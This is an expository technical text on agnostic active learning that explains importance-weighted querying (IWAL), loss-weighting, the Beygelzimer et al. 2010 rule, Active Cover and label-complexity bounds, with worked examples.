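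The learner picks each cluster with probability proportional to its size times the upper bound on its error. Large clusters that look pure still get a few queries.

Suppose the tree for the four-group example first separates A and B from C and D. About one in ten queries in the first cluster falls in B, so 30 queries there have only about a 4% chance of missing B. The "+" labels from B raise the cluster's estimated error, so the learner queries it more and eventually splits A from B. It can also separate the two halves of C this way if the tree has a division near 5. When the budget runs out, the learner gives each cluster its majority label, and the fully labelled pool can then be used to train a classifier from any hypothesis class. A threshold fitted to this pool would fall between A and B.

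If the tree contains a division into m clusters whose majority labels are wrong for a share η of the pool, then about m/η labels, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to label the pool with an error of at most 4η. This holds even if the learner queries clusters in proportion to their size. Favouring impure clusters can waste queries when a cluster is evenly mixed at every level, because the learner keeps querying it without improving it. Dasgupta and Hsu show that in such cases either the other clusters still get at least half as many queries as under random sampling, or the current labelling is already not much worse than the best available.

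In Dasgupta and Hsu's 2008 experiments, the tree for 10,000 handwritten digits worked well, and 400 labels were enough to find 50 clusters whose majority labels were wrong for about 12% of the images. A classifier trained on the cluster labels was more accurate than one trained with uncertainty sampling until about 2,000 labels, when most of the remaining queries went to easily confused digits such as 3, 5 and 8. For newsgroup posts, raw word counts gave poor clusters, so they had to try several other ways of representing the text.

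The method did especially well at finding rare classes. In a set of 43,500 examples where the smallest of seven classes made up 0.014%, it needed 880 queries to find at least one example of each class, while random sampling needed over 8,000.

### The costs of a version space

Version spaces are hard to compute. Cohn and colleagues found that the disagreement region quickly becomes complicated even for rectangles in two dimensions, and that it cannot feasibly be computed exactly for a large neural network. They approximated it with two networks that both fitted the labels, one trained to predict "+" as rarely as possible and the other as often as possible, and queried points where the two disagreed. Dasgupta and colleagues' method needs only two training runs per point, but each run must find the classifier with the fewest mistakes. For linear classifiers in high dimensions that problem is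 NP-hard, so in practice people minimise a smoother loss instead, and the proof no longer applies.

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) adds that the approach is brittle. The slack allows for noisy labels and unlucky samples, but not for a modelling mistake or a training run that stops at a poor solution. If a bad run makes h₋ look much worse than it should, the learner may infer "+" for a point that h* labels "−". The learner never rechecks inferred labels, so from then on it considers only classifiers that agree with the "+", which permanently excludes h*.

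The collected data is also hard to reuse with a different hypothesis class. In the four-group example, once the learner has settled on thresholds between A and B, it infers "+" for new points in the left half of C, whose true labels are "−". These errors don't affect comparisons among the remaining thresholds, because all of those thresholds make the same mistake. But if somebody later wants to fit a rule that can switch three times along the line, the perfect rule of that kind will appear to be wrong throughout the left half of C. Throwing away the inferred labels doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining queried points come mostly from places where thresholds disagreed, so they have the original sampling bias.

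## Weighting each label by the inverse of its query probability

A learner can remove the sampling bias from its queried labels and reuse them with any hypothesis class if it decides at random whether to query each label and records the probability of querying it. The idea comes from survey statistics.

Suppose a statistics office wants to know how many people work in a region with 100 large firms, averaging 500 staff each, and 10,000 small firms, averaging 5. The true total is 100,000. The office surveys every large firm and a random 1% of the small ones, so its sample has about 100 firms of each kind. The average firm in the sample has about 252 staff. Multiplying that by the region's 10,100 firms gives about 2.55 million workers, more than 25 times the true total.

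Dividing each firm's answer by its chance of being in the sample corrects the bias. Large firms were certain to be sampled, so each counts once, while each small firm had a 1/100 chance and counts 100 times. The estimate becomes 50,000 + 100 × 500 = 100,000, which is correct. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, give the usual intuition that a unit's weight is the number of population units it represents.

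Horvitz and Thompson published the general method in 1952 for sampling without replacement, and Hansen and Hurwitz had found the analogous result for sampling with replacement in 1943. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that the method mattered because it showed that an estimate can be unbiased even when some units are more likely than others to enter the sample, as long as the statistician knows the probabilities and none is zero.

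### Early uses in active learning

Sugiyama (2006), in *Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression*, used weights to fit regression models, building on work by Wiens in 2000 and by Kanamori and Shimodaira in 2003. In this approach the experimenter draws all the training points from a chosen density q(x) before seeing any labels. If the population has density p₀(x), the experimenter then fits the function f̂ that minimises

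Σ (p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)) · (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

A point from a region that is half as common in the training data as in the population counts double. On average this gives the right quantity, because q cancels:

∫ (f̂(x) − f(x))² · (p₀(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx = ∫ (f̂(x) − f(x))² · p₀(x) dx.

In the earlier example, the data follow y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best fit of the wrong model y = βx is β = 0.75. If the experimenter draws points from the density q(x) = 0.5 + x, which makes values near 1 three times as common as values near 0, ordinary least squares converges to β = 0.78. Weighting each point by 1/(0.5 + x) makes it converge to 0.75. Weighting could not have corrected the estimate of the learner that always queried x = 1, because it had no other points to weight.

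Bach's *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* lets the query distribution change after every label, as it does in most active learning. It weights each point by p₀(x)/q(x), where q is the distribution from which the learner drew that point. The proofs cover wrong models when the learner picks its points independently of one another, and adaptive queries when the model is correct, but not adaptive queries with a wrong model, where weights matter most. Because the weights can have high variance, Bach limited that variance and searched for the best compromise between the importance weights and milder ones.

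Sugiyama's method requires the population density p₀, or a reasonable estimate of it. A learner that works on a stream needs neither. The points in the stream already follow p₀, so if the learner queries each point x with probability p(x), the queried points have a density proportional to p₀(x) · p(x). The ratio of the population density to the density of the queried points is then proportional to 1/p(x), which the learner knows because it chose p(x).

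### The algorithm

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, turned this into an algorithm that is consistent for any distribution and any finite hypothesis class, even when the queries depend on earlier labels. They call it IWAL. It treats each point in the stream as follows:

1. The learner sees the point xₜ.
2. It sets a query probability pₜ, based on xₜ and on the history, which consists of all earlier points, query probabilities and coin flips, and the labels it has queried.
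3. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability pₜ. On heads, it requests the label yₜ and stores the example with a weight of 1/pₜ. On tails, it stores nothing.
4. It picks the classifier in H with the smallest weighted loss, which is the sum of weight times loss over the stored examples.

Step 2 doesn't specify how to set pₜ. The rule for setting it largely determines how many labels the learner saves, but the weights correct the bias under any rule that keeps pₜ above zero.

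Step 4 works with any bounded loss function. The earlier agnostic algorithms counted mistakes and were hard to adapt to other losses, whereas this one can minimise a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, and keep its guarantee. The guarantee is then that the learner converges to the classifier in the class with the smallest logistic loss, which may not make the fewest mistakes.

Some training programs don't accept weights. Beygelzimer and colleagues used a method called costing for a decision-tree learner, which keeps each stored example with a probability proportional to its weight and discards the rest. If the largest possible weight is 10, the probability of keeping an example is its weight divided by 10. A point with query probability pₜ has weight 1/pₜ, so it enters the training set with probability pₜ · (1/pₜ)/10 = 1/10, whatever pₜ was. The training set is therefore as representative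 as a random tenth of the stream, although the learner discards some of the labels it requested.

### Why the weighted risk is unbiased

Let Qₜ be 1 if the coin for point t came up heads and 0 if it came up tails. After T points, the weighted empirical risk of a classifier h is

R̂_w(h) = (1/T) · [(Q₁/p₁) · ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + (Q_T/p_T) · ℓ(h(x_T), y_T)].

R̂_w(h) sums over every point in the stream and divides by the number of points, not the number of labels. An unqueried point contributes zero, so the learner can compute R̂_w(h) without knowing that point's label.

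To show that R̂_w(h) has expected value R(h), fix a classifier h and look at the term for point t. Suppose for a moment that the history, xₜ and the hidden label yₜ are all given. Then pₜ is a definite number, because it depends only on the history and xₜ, and the coin is the only thing still random. It comes up heads with probability pₜ, whatever yₜ happens to be. So

E[(Qₜ/pₜ) · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ) | history, xₜ, yₜ] = pₜ · (1/pₜ) · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ) + (1 − pₜ) · 0 = ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ).

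For example, if h is wrong about a point with a query probability of 0.1, the term is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1.

Next, average over the point itself. The pair (xₜ, yₜ) is a fresh draw from P and doesn't depend on the history, so

E[(Qₜ/pₜ) · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ) | history] = E[ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ)] = R(h).

This holds for every possible history, so it also holds on average over histories. Each of the T terms therefore has expected value R(h), and so does their mean:

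E[R̂_w(h)] = R(h).

The query probabilities cancel, however complicated the rule that produced them. The proof doesn't depend on H either, so the same weighted labels give an unbiased estimate for classifiers outside the class the learner was using. Beygelzimer and colleagues stressed this advantage over version-space methods in 2010. But the result applies to a classifier fixed in advance, so the weights don't prevent overfitting in step 4.

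### The four groups with weights

Suppose 10,000 points arrive from the four groups in exact proportion to their population shares. The learner estimates that the boundary is in C, so it queries points there with probability 1 and points elsewhere with probability 0.1.

| Group | Points | Query probability | Expected labels | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 0.1 | 450 | 10 | 4,500 |
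| B | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| C | 500 | 1 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| D | 4,500 | 0.1 | 450 | 10 | 4,500 |

The learner requests about 1,450 labels. The threshold at 5 misclassifies all of B, and the best threshold misclassifies the left half of C. Without weights, the threshold at 5 makes about 50 mistakes on the labelled points and the best threshold makes 250, so the learner still chooses the threshold at 5 even with random exploration.

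With weights, each mistake in B counts ten times. The threshold at 5 now has about 500 weighted mistakes, while the best threshold still has 250. Dividing by 10,000 gives 5% and 2.5%, the true population risks. Somebody could later use the same 1,450 labels to fit a rule with three switches, and the perfect rule of that kind would have a weighted risk of zero.

The weighted total of 500 is an average, because it depends on how many of the 500 coins flipped for points in B come up heads. The number of heads has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7, and each label counts ten times, so the weighted total has a standard deviation of about 67. The 250 mistakes in C don't depend on coin flips, because the learner queries every point there. The gap of 250 between the two totals is thus 3.7 standard deviations. The learner would choose the wrong threshold only if it got about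 25 labels or fewer from B, which has a probability below one in 10,000.

In a real stream, the number of points from each group also varies, which raises the standard deviation of the gap to about 72, so the gap is about 3.5 standard deviations. A passive learner with 1,450 random labels would do equally well, with a gap of about 36 mistakes and a standard deviation of about 10. In this example, the weights remove the bias, but the active learner saves no labels. It uses 900 labels on A and D, where both thresholds are right, and skips nine-tenths of B, where the thresholds disagree. If it had also queried every point in B, it would have used 1,900 labels and could have compared the two thresholds as precisely as if it had labelled all 10,000 points.

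### Conditions for the correction

The first requirement is positivity, which means that every point must have a nonzero query probability. If the learner never queries a region, the points there contribute nothing to the weighted risk, and the expected weighted risk falls short of R(h) by the loss h incurs there. With a query probability of zero in B, the threshold at 5 would have a weighted risk of zero and the best threshold would have a weighted risk of 2.5%, so the learner would repeat its earlier mistake. For the same reason, weights can't correct the bias of plain uncertainty sampling. It queries the least certain point with probability 1 and every other point with probability 0, so all its labels get a weight of 1, which is the same as not weighting them.

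If all the classifiers under comparison have the same loss at a point, its query probability can be zero without changing their ranking, as with A². But the weighted risk is then no longer an unbiased estimate of the population risk, and the labels are again unsafe to reuse with another hypothesis class.

Positive query probabilities make the estimate unbiased but don't guarantee that it is accurate. Suppose the learner queries point t with probability 1/t². Every probability is above zero, so the weighted risk has the right expected value after any number of points. But the expected number of queries over an endless stream is only 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.6. As a result, the weighted risk is almost always close to zero and, on rare occasions, enormous. A consistent learner needs query probabilities that shrink more slowly.

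The learner also has to record the probability used in each coin flip, because it depends on the classifier at the time and can't be worked out later from the final classifier alone. If a bug had stored 0.2 instead of 0.1 for the points in B, each label there would have a weight of 5, the threshold at 5 would have about 250 weighted mistakes, and the two thresholds would tie. De Waal and Scholtus describe the same difficulty with opt-in online surveys, where the statistician usually doesn't know anybody's chance of taking part and has to estimate it or model the answers. An active learner sets the probabilities itself, so it only has to record them.

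The coin flip must also be independent of the unseen label, given the history and the point. A learner can't look at a label it hasn't requested, so this condition is more likely to fail because of the people who supply the labels. Suppose a spam filter asks users about certain messages, and they always reply when the message is spam but only half the time when it is not. Labels for good messages then arrive at half the recorded rate, so mistakes on those messages count half as much as they should. Survey statisticians call this non-response. Their usual corrections depend on choosing a suitable model, so the guarantee from random sampling alone no longer holds.

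Finally, the stream must consist of independent draws from the population on which people will use the classifier, because the weights correct only for the learner's choices. If the stream contains last year's messages and the filter will sort next year's, the weighted risk is an unbiased estimate of the risk on last year's messages.

### Dependent samples

Consistency also requires the weighted risk to converge to its expected value for every classifier in the class at once. Standard inequalities guarantee this for independent examples, but the weighted examples are not independent. If an early label from B moves the learner's threshold, it changes the later query probabilities, which affect which points the learner labels and how much weight it gives each label.

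Beygelzimer and colleagues handle this dependence with a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A gambler's winnings in a fair game form a martingale. The gambler can raise or lower the stakes based on earlier results, which makes the rounds dependent, but no such strategy changes the expected winnings.

For a fixed classifier h, let

Uₜ = (Qₜ/pₜ) · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ) − R(h).

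The unbiasedness proof showed that Uₜ has expected value zero given the history, so the running total Zₜ = U₁ + … + Uₜ is a martingale. The changing query probabilities correspond to the gambler's stakes. After T points, Z_T = T · (R̂_w(h) − R(h)), so if Z_T is small compared with T, the weighted risk is close to the population risk.

Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale can wander if each step has a known maximum size. Suppose every query probability is at least p_min and the loss lies between 0 and 1. No step can then be larger than 1/p_min, and the inequality gives, for any λ > 0,

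P(|R̂_w(h) − R(h)| > λ/(p_min · √T)) < 2e^(−λ²/2).

This probability bound is for one classifier. The chance that at least one of the |H| classifiers in H exceeds the limit is at most |H| times that bound. Setting λ² = 2(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) makes this product equal δ.

The result is Theorem 1 of the 2008 paper. For any distribution and any finite hypothesis class, if pₜ ≥ p_min > 0 for every t up to T, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

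|R̂_w(h) − R(h)| ≤ (√2/p_min) · √((ln |H| + ln(2/δ))/T).

The learner's choice ĥ has a weighted risk no higher than that of h*, and both weighted risks are within B_T of their true values, where B_T is the right-hand side of the bound, so R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2B_T. As T grows, B_T goes to zero and the learner's risk converges to that of the best classifier in the class. The theorem also fills the gap in Bach's analysis, since it doesn't require a correct model or queries that are independent of earlier labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues state it for finite classes for simplicity and note that the argument extends to infinite classes with finite VC dimension.

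### The worst case and the variance

The drawback of this safety is the factor 1/p_min. Beygelzimer and colleagues compare Theorem 1 with a standard bound for passive learning and conclude that the active learner needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels, though the constant depends on which passive bound one uses. If p_min is 0.1, the active learner needs at most 200 times as many labels.

That is far too pessimistic. A learner that used a query probability of 0.1 for every point would label a random tenth of the stream and need about as many labels as a passive learner. In one experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues set p_min to 0.1 and trained decision trees to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. The active learner used 65.6% of the labels and did as well as a passive learner that used all of them. On five other data sets, its error rate ranged from 3.1 percentage points below the passive learner's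 to 0.8 points above, and it queried between 40% and 82% of the labels.

The bound is loose because Azuma's inequality uses only the largest possible size of a step. A weighted mistake can be as large as 1/p, but it is that large only with probability p and is zero the rest of the time. Its mean square is

p · (1/p)² = 1/p,

and subtracting the square of its mean leaves a variance of 1/p − 1. With p = 0.1, the variance is 9, while the square of the largest value is 100. The noise in the four-group example comes from the same formula: 500 points in B with a variance of 9 each have a total variance of 4,500, and the square root of that is 67.

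In 2010, Beygelzimer and colleagues proved a bound that uses the variance. Let f be any function of a point and its label with values between −1 and 1, such as the difference between the losses of two classifiers. Let M be the largest value of 1/pₜ among the points where f is not zero, and let r be an upper limit on 1/pₜ set in advance. For any u ≥ 0, the weighted average of f over T points is within

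√(2Mu/T) + √(2u/T) + Mu/(3T)

of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − 2(3 + log₂ r)e^(−u/2). When T is large, the first term dominates, and M is now inside the square root. The number of points needed for a given precision therefore grows in proportion to 1/p, where Theorem 1 has 1/p². For a query probability of 0.1, that is a factor of 10 instead of 100.

The proof is harder because each term's variance depends on a random query probability. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore divide the possible values of M into ranges, each twice as large as the last, and prove the bound for each range separately, which is where log₂ r comes from. The limit r can be very high without much effect on the result, so the bound depends mainly on the probabilities the learner used at the points where f isn't zero.

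If we compare only the two thresholds for the four groups, again with query probabilities of 0.1 and 1, Theorem 1 guarantees with 95% confidence that the better threshold has the lower weighted risk after about 5.6 million points. The 2010 bound guarantees this after about 620,000, but the direct calculation showed that 10,000 are plenty. Even the 2010 bound allows for the two classifiers differing at every point, while these thresholds differ on only 7.5% of the population. Such bounds are good evidence that the method converges, but they are a poor guide to how many labels to buy.

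Both bounds also become useless for very large hypothesis classes. The first contains ln |H|, and the second needs a similar term to cover a whole class. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, replace the size of the class with a measure of how strongly the final classifier depends on the points the learner saw. They imagine that two candidate points arrive in every round and a fair coin decides which one the learner gets. If the final classifier's weighted loss on one of these points reveals little about how the coin fell, then the learner's weighted training risk is, on average, close to its population risk. Their bound adds up this information over all rounds. It still contains the factor 1/p_min, and it limits only the average gap over many runs, so it gives no high-probability guarantee for a single run.

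## Setting the query probability, and how many labels it saves

Importance weights remove the bias for any positive query probabilities, so the learner can choose probabilities that save labels. Low probabilities lead to fewer label requests, but each label the learner gets then carries a large weight, which makes the weighted risks noisy.

The learner's job is to compare classifiers, so the noise that matters is in the difference between two weighted risks. Let f(x, y) be the difference between two classifiers' losses on a point. If the learner queries x with probability p(x), then after T points the variance of the estimated gap is about E[f²/p]/T, and the learner has requested about T · E[p] labels. The number of labels it needs for a given precision is therefore proportional to

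E[f²/p] · E[p].

Halving every probability doubles the first factor and halves the second, so the learner requests just as many labels over a stream twice as long. It can save labels only by using different probabilities for different inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product is smallest when p(x) is proportional to the size of f at x. With the 0-1 loss, that means querying only where the two classifiers disagree.

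In the four-group example, the best threshold and the threshold at 5 disagree on B and the left half of C, which hold 7.5% of the population. For a passive learner, the product is 0.075. For the learner that queries with probability 1 in C and 0.1 elsewhere, it is 0.076, which is why that learner saved no labels. A learner that queried only where the two thresholds disagree would reduce the product to 0.075², or 0.0056, and would need 7.5% as many labels as the passive learner.

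There is no way to know in advance which two classifiers will compete most closely for the lowest error, so a practical rule for setting the query probability has to keep many comparisons accurate at once.

### Loss-weighting

The rule that Beygelzimer and colleagues proposed in 2008, called loss-weighting, keeps a version space. After t points, a classifier survives if its weighted risk is within

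Δₜ = √((8/t) · ln(2t(t + 1)|H|²/δ))

of the lowest weighted risk among the survivors, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. When the next point x arrives, the learner works out the loss that each survivor would have on x for each possible label. The query probability is the widest spread it finds:

p = max over survivors f, g and labels y of [ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(g(x), y)].

With the 0-1 loss, the query probability is 1 if any two surviving hypotheses disagree about the point's label and 0 if they all agree. The learner therefore queries exactly the points in the disagreement region, and each gets a weight of 1.

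Smoother losses can give fractional query probabilities. Suppose each classifier gives a point a score z between −3 and 3, and the learner uses the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yz)), divided by its largest possible value, 3.05, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the surviving classifiers give a certain point scores from 1 to 2, so they all predict "+" but with different confidence. Their losses differ by at most 0.06 if the label is "+" and by up to 0.27 if it is "−". The query probability is the larger difference, 0.27, and the label gets a weight of about 3.75 if the learner requests it.

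### Why there is no fixed minimum

The earlier consistency theorem required every query probability to be at least some p_min, because a single weighted loss can be as large as 1/p. Loss-weighting has no such minimum and can even set a probability to zero. It still works because the learner only needs the differences between the surviving hypotheses' losses, and its rule for setting probabilities limits how large a weighted difference can be.

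Take two classifiers f and g that are still in the version space after T points. Classifiers never re-enter the version space, so both were there at every earlier step as well. At each of those steps, the query probability was the widest spread among all survivors, so it was at least as large as the difference between f and g:

pₜ ≥ |ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ) − ℓ(g(xₜ), yₜ)|.

Dividing the difference by pₜ therefore gives a number no larger than 1. In the logistic example, a weight of 3.75 multiplies a difference of at most 0.27. A smaller probability would give a larger weight, but that weight would multiply a smaller difference. If the probability is zero, f and g have the same loss on the point, so skipping it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

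The rest is the same martingale argument as before. After subtracting the true gap R(f) − R(g), each step has size at most 2, whatever the query probabilities were. Azuma's inequality then bounds the chance that the weighted gap is off by more than Δ_T:

P(error > Δ_T) ≤ 2e^(−TΔ_T²/8) = δ/(T(T + 1)|H|²).

There are at most |H|² pairs of classifiers, and the sum of 1/(T(T + 1)) over all T is 1, so the chance of at least one failure is at most δ.

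If no failure occurs, the best classifier h* always survives. Its true risk is no higher than any other classifier's, so its weighted risk can exceed the lowest weighted risk by at most Δ_T, which is the slack. Any two survivors at step T also have true risks within 2Δ_{T−1} of each other. This guarantee is similar to that of a passive learner that has seen all T labels.

As with the earlier bounds, the constants are poor. For 1,000 classifiers and a 5% chance of failure, the bound guarantees that the learner's risk is within 34 percentage points of the best classifier's after 10,000 data points, and within 4 after a million.

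### How many labels loss-weighting requests

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the expected number of labels requested over the first T points is at most

4θK · (νT + O(√(T · ln(|H|T/δ)))).

Here ν is the risk of h*, as before, θ is the disagreement coefficient, extended to general losses, and K is the slope asymmetry of the loss function. Changing a prediction from one value to another changes the loss by some amount if the label is "+" and by some amount if it is "−". K is the largest possible ratio between these two amounts. For the 0-1 loss, K is 1. For the logistic loss with scores between −B and B, K is at most 1 + e^B, or about 21 when B is 3.

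The νT term comes from classifiers that are as good as the best one, h*, or nearly as good. Suppose h* is wrong on 5% of the population and another classifier is wrong on a different 5%. They disagree on 10% of the population, and because they are equally good, no number of labels will rule the second one out. The learner therefore keeps querying points where they disagree for as long as the stream lasts. In general, a classifier that has not been ruled out and has risk ν + 2Δ can disagree with h* on at most 2ν + 2Δ of the population, since one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. The coefficient θ converts this limit into a bound on the size of the region where any of the remaining classifiers disagree, and K adapts the argument to losses other than 0-1.

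The square-root term comes from sampling noise. Early on, the slack Δ is large and many poor classifiers survive, so the learner queries often. The slack adds up to about √T over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. When some classifier is perfect, only this term remains, so the learner needs roughly the square root of the number of labels a passive learner would use. That is a big saving, but still far more labels than the logarithmic number that binary search needs.

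For thresholds with the 0-1 loss, θ is 2 and K is 1, so the first term is 8νT, where ν is the best threshold's error rate. If ν is 5%, the learner can query 40% of a long stream and stay within the bound. Once ν reaches 12.5%, the bound exceeds T and no longer guarantees that the learner saves any labels. With the logistic loss and a K of 21, the guarantee is lost when ν is about 0.6%, even if θ is still 2.

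The rule can save labels even when K is infinite, which makes the bound useless. K is infinite for the hinge loss, which is common for linear classifiers, and for the squared loss when predictions can match the labels exactly. Beygelzimer and colleagues give an example with the squared loss in which a fraction 1 − β of the points are at the origin. Every linear function without a constant term predicts zero there, so all the classifiers have the same loss and the learner never queries those points. It therefore needs only a fraction β of the labels that a passive learner needs.

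### Comparing the best classifier with its best opponent

Loss-weighting has to search a version space for every new point, which is hard for most hypothesis classes. For linear classifiers with a convex loss, the search is a convex optimisation problem that a computer can solve, but for decision trees or neural networks the problem is not convex.

In 2010, Beygelzimer and colleagues replaced the version space with two training runs over the whole hypothesis class. When point number k arrives, the learner does the following:

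1. It finds h, the classifier with the lowest weighted error so far.
2. It finds h′, the classifier with the lowest weighted error among those that label the new point differently from h.
3. It computes the gap G between the two weighted errors and sets the query probability to roughly

min{1, (1/G² + 1/G) · C₀ log k/(k − 1)}.

If G is small, some classifier that disagrees about this point is nearly as good as the current best, and the label could help decide between them, so the probability is 1. The probability is lower when G is large, because every classifier that disagrees is already much worse than the current best. The constant C₀ controls how cautious the learner is. In theory it grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, but Beygelzimer and colleagues set it to 8 in their experiments.

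In the four-group example, suppose the learner has seen 10,000 points and the weighted errors are close to the true ones, so h is the best threshold, which lies between A and B. With C₀ = 8 and the other constants as in the experiments, the learner always queries a point when G is below about 9%.

- For a point in B, h′ is at worst the threshold at 5, which labels all of B "−". Its error is 5% against 2.5%, so G is at most 2.5% and the learner always queries.
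- For a point in C, G is between 2.5% and 5%, so the learner always queries here too.
- For a point in the middle of A, h′ has to label the upper half of A "+", which adds errors on 22.5% of the population. The query probability is 0.21.
- For a point in the middle of D, G is 27.5% and the query probability is 0.15.

These probabilities are much better than the hand-picked ones, since the learner queries all of B as well as C. Averaged over the population, the query probability is still high after 10,000 points, at about 41%, largely because of points near the edges of A and D, where G is small. It falls to about 18% after 100,000 points.

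The proof that this is safe depends on which comparisons the large weights affect. A point gets a low query probability only if every classifier that disagreed with the leader there had a much higher weighted error at the time. If one of those classifiers later became the leader, and h* agreed with the old leader about the point, the new leader's weighted error relative to that of h* would have to have fallen by far more than the deviation bound allows. Beygelzimer and colleagues use this to show that, with high probability, the query probability was at least 1/2 at every point where the learner's final choice disagrees with h*, so no weight larger than 2 affects the comparison between them. The weighted errors of bad classifiers can be very noisy, but they are too far above the leader's for the noise to change which classifier the learner chooses.

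After n points, the learner's error is within

√(2C₀ log n/(n − 1)) + 2C₀ log n/(n − 1)

of the best, about what a passive learner would guarantee with n labels. The expected number of labels is at most

2θνn + O(θ√(C₀ n log n) + θC₀ log³ n),

which has the same form as the bound for loss-weighting. Some version-space algorithms have somewhat better bounds, so the simpler computation has a price.

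The bound improves if there are no near-ties. In the four-group example, a threshold that disagrees with the best one on a share s of the population is worse by at least s/3, so a threshold that is almost as good must agree with the best one on almost everyone. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the νn term disappears under this kind of condition. The number of labels then grows like √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a stream 100 times as long needs about 10 times as many labels.

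The 2010 rule never sets a query probability to zero, as loss-weighting can, so its weighted labels are safe to reuse with another class. The proved minimum for point k is only 1/k^k, but Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis indicates that the typical probability shrinks only as a power of k.

### Minimising queries directly

The 2010 rule considers only one opponent at a time. Active Cover, an algorithm from 2015, instead treats the whole set of query probabilities as an optimisation problem. It looks for the probabilities that keep querying as low as possible, subject to a limit for every classifier h on

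E[1{h(x) ≠ ĥ(x)}/p(x)],

where ĥ is the current best classifier and the numerator is 1 where the two disagree and 0 elsewhere. This is the quantity E[f²/p] from the start of the section, so each limit caps the noise in one comparison. Classifiers that already look poor get looser limits, because even a noisy comparison is enough to rule them out.

A rough calculation for the four groups shows why this can save so many labels. Suppose the stream has 10,000 points and each gap must be at least four standard deviations wide. The threshold at 5 is 2.5 percentage points worse than the best one and disagrees with it on 7.5% of the population. A query probability of 0.19 in B and the left half of C is enough to separate them, which takes about 144 labels. A threshold in the middle of A is 22.5 points worse than the best one and disagrees with it on 22.5% of the population. For that threshold, a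 probability of 0.007 in the upper half of A is enough, which takes about 16 labels. The learner uses 160 labels in total, while a passive learner would need about 1,900 to separate the threshold at 5 from the best one equally well.

A real learner would use more labels, because it has to estimate the gaps from the labels it is collecting and satisfy the limits for all classifiers at once, including many that are nearly tied with the best. Even so, Active Cover has better label bounds than earlier practical algorithms, and much better ones on some problems. Like the version-space methods, it infers labels where the good classifiers all agree, so its data is less suitable for reuse with another class of classifiers.

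### The fewest labels any learner can use

All these bounds contain a term proportional to νT, and no cleverer rule can remove it in the worst case. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that for any class with VC dimension d greater than 1, and any ν and ε with 2ε ≤ ν ≤ 1/4, there is a distribution on which the best error is ν and every active learner needs on the order of

dν²/ε²

labels to have an even chance of getting within ε of it.

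The proof uses d points that the class can label in every possible way. One of them holds most of the population, and its label is always "+". Each of the others is like a slightly biased coin that comes up "+" a little more or a little less than half the time. To get within ε of the best error, the learner has to determine which label is more common for most of the coins. If ν is 10% and ε is 1%, the coins together hold 24% of the population, and each shows its more common label 58% of the time. Finding the more common label for one coin takes on the order of 1/0.083², or about 144, flips. An active learner cannot reduce this number, because the flips are independent.

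The active learner can skip the common point, whose label it already knows. A passive learner spends 76% of its labels there, so it needs about four times as many labels in total. In general, the number of labels a passive learner needs grows as dν/ε², and the active learner needs about ν times as many.

*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) confirms that the passive figure is the right one to compare with. With n random labels and failure probability δ, the best possible excess error is of order √(ν(d + log(1/δ))/n), plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/n. Solving for n gives a leading term of ν(d + log(1/δ))/ε². For d = 10 and ε = 1%, and leaving out constants and the part that depends on δ, the leading terms are:

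| Best achievable error ν | Passive, dν/ε² | Active, dν²/ε² | Active as a share of passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 1/50 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 1/20 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1/10 |
| 25% | 25,000 | 6,250 | 1/4 |

Both columns increase with ν, but the active one increases faster, so the savings shrink as the problem gets noisier. The top row overstates the savings, because at low ν the smaller terms that the table leaves out can easily exceed 40 labels. The constant in the proof of the lower bound is at most 1/125, so the theorem shows how the number of labels required grows but doesn't give a realistic label budget.

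### Removing the disagreement coefficient

Until recently, no general algorithm had a guarantee that matched this lower bound. The leading terms of the upper bounds were about θν times the passive requirement. For an interval that covers 1% of the population, θ is 100, so with a best error of 5% those terms were about five times the passive requirement, while the lower bound allowed a twentieth of it.

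In 2025, Hanneke closed this gap by removing θ from the leading term for every hypothesis class. What remains is the passive term times a factor proportional to ν, which gives an order of

ν²(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

which matches the lower bound. Every class therefore benefits from active learning in the agnostic setting, at least once the target ε is small enough for the leading term to dominate. A narrow interval is still hard to find in the first place. That search adds a cost that doesn't grow as 1/ε², so it belongs in the remaining terms, and with a modest label budget those terms can be the larger part.

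Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, describe the 2025 algorithm's strategy as isolating the regions where variance is high while gradually pruning the class. Their own algorithm, which is for passive learning, isolates regions in a similar way. It repeatedly looks for two classifiers that both seem nearly optimal but disagree on a large share of the population, and sets aside the region where they disagree. It takes many labels to tell which classifier in such a pair is better.

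Neither isolating regions nor pruning the class requires importance weights. But pruning brings back the computational problems of version spaces, and searching a large class for pairs of nearly optimal classifiers is harder still. Hanneke's theorem is about how many labels are enough, and would be hard to turn into a program for training a large model.

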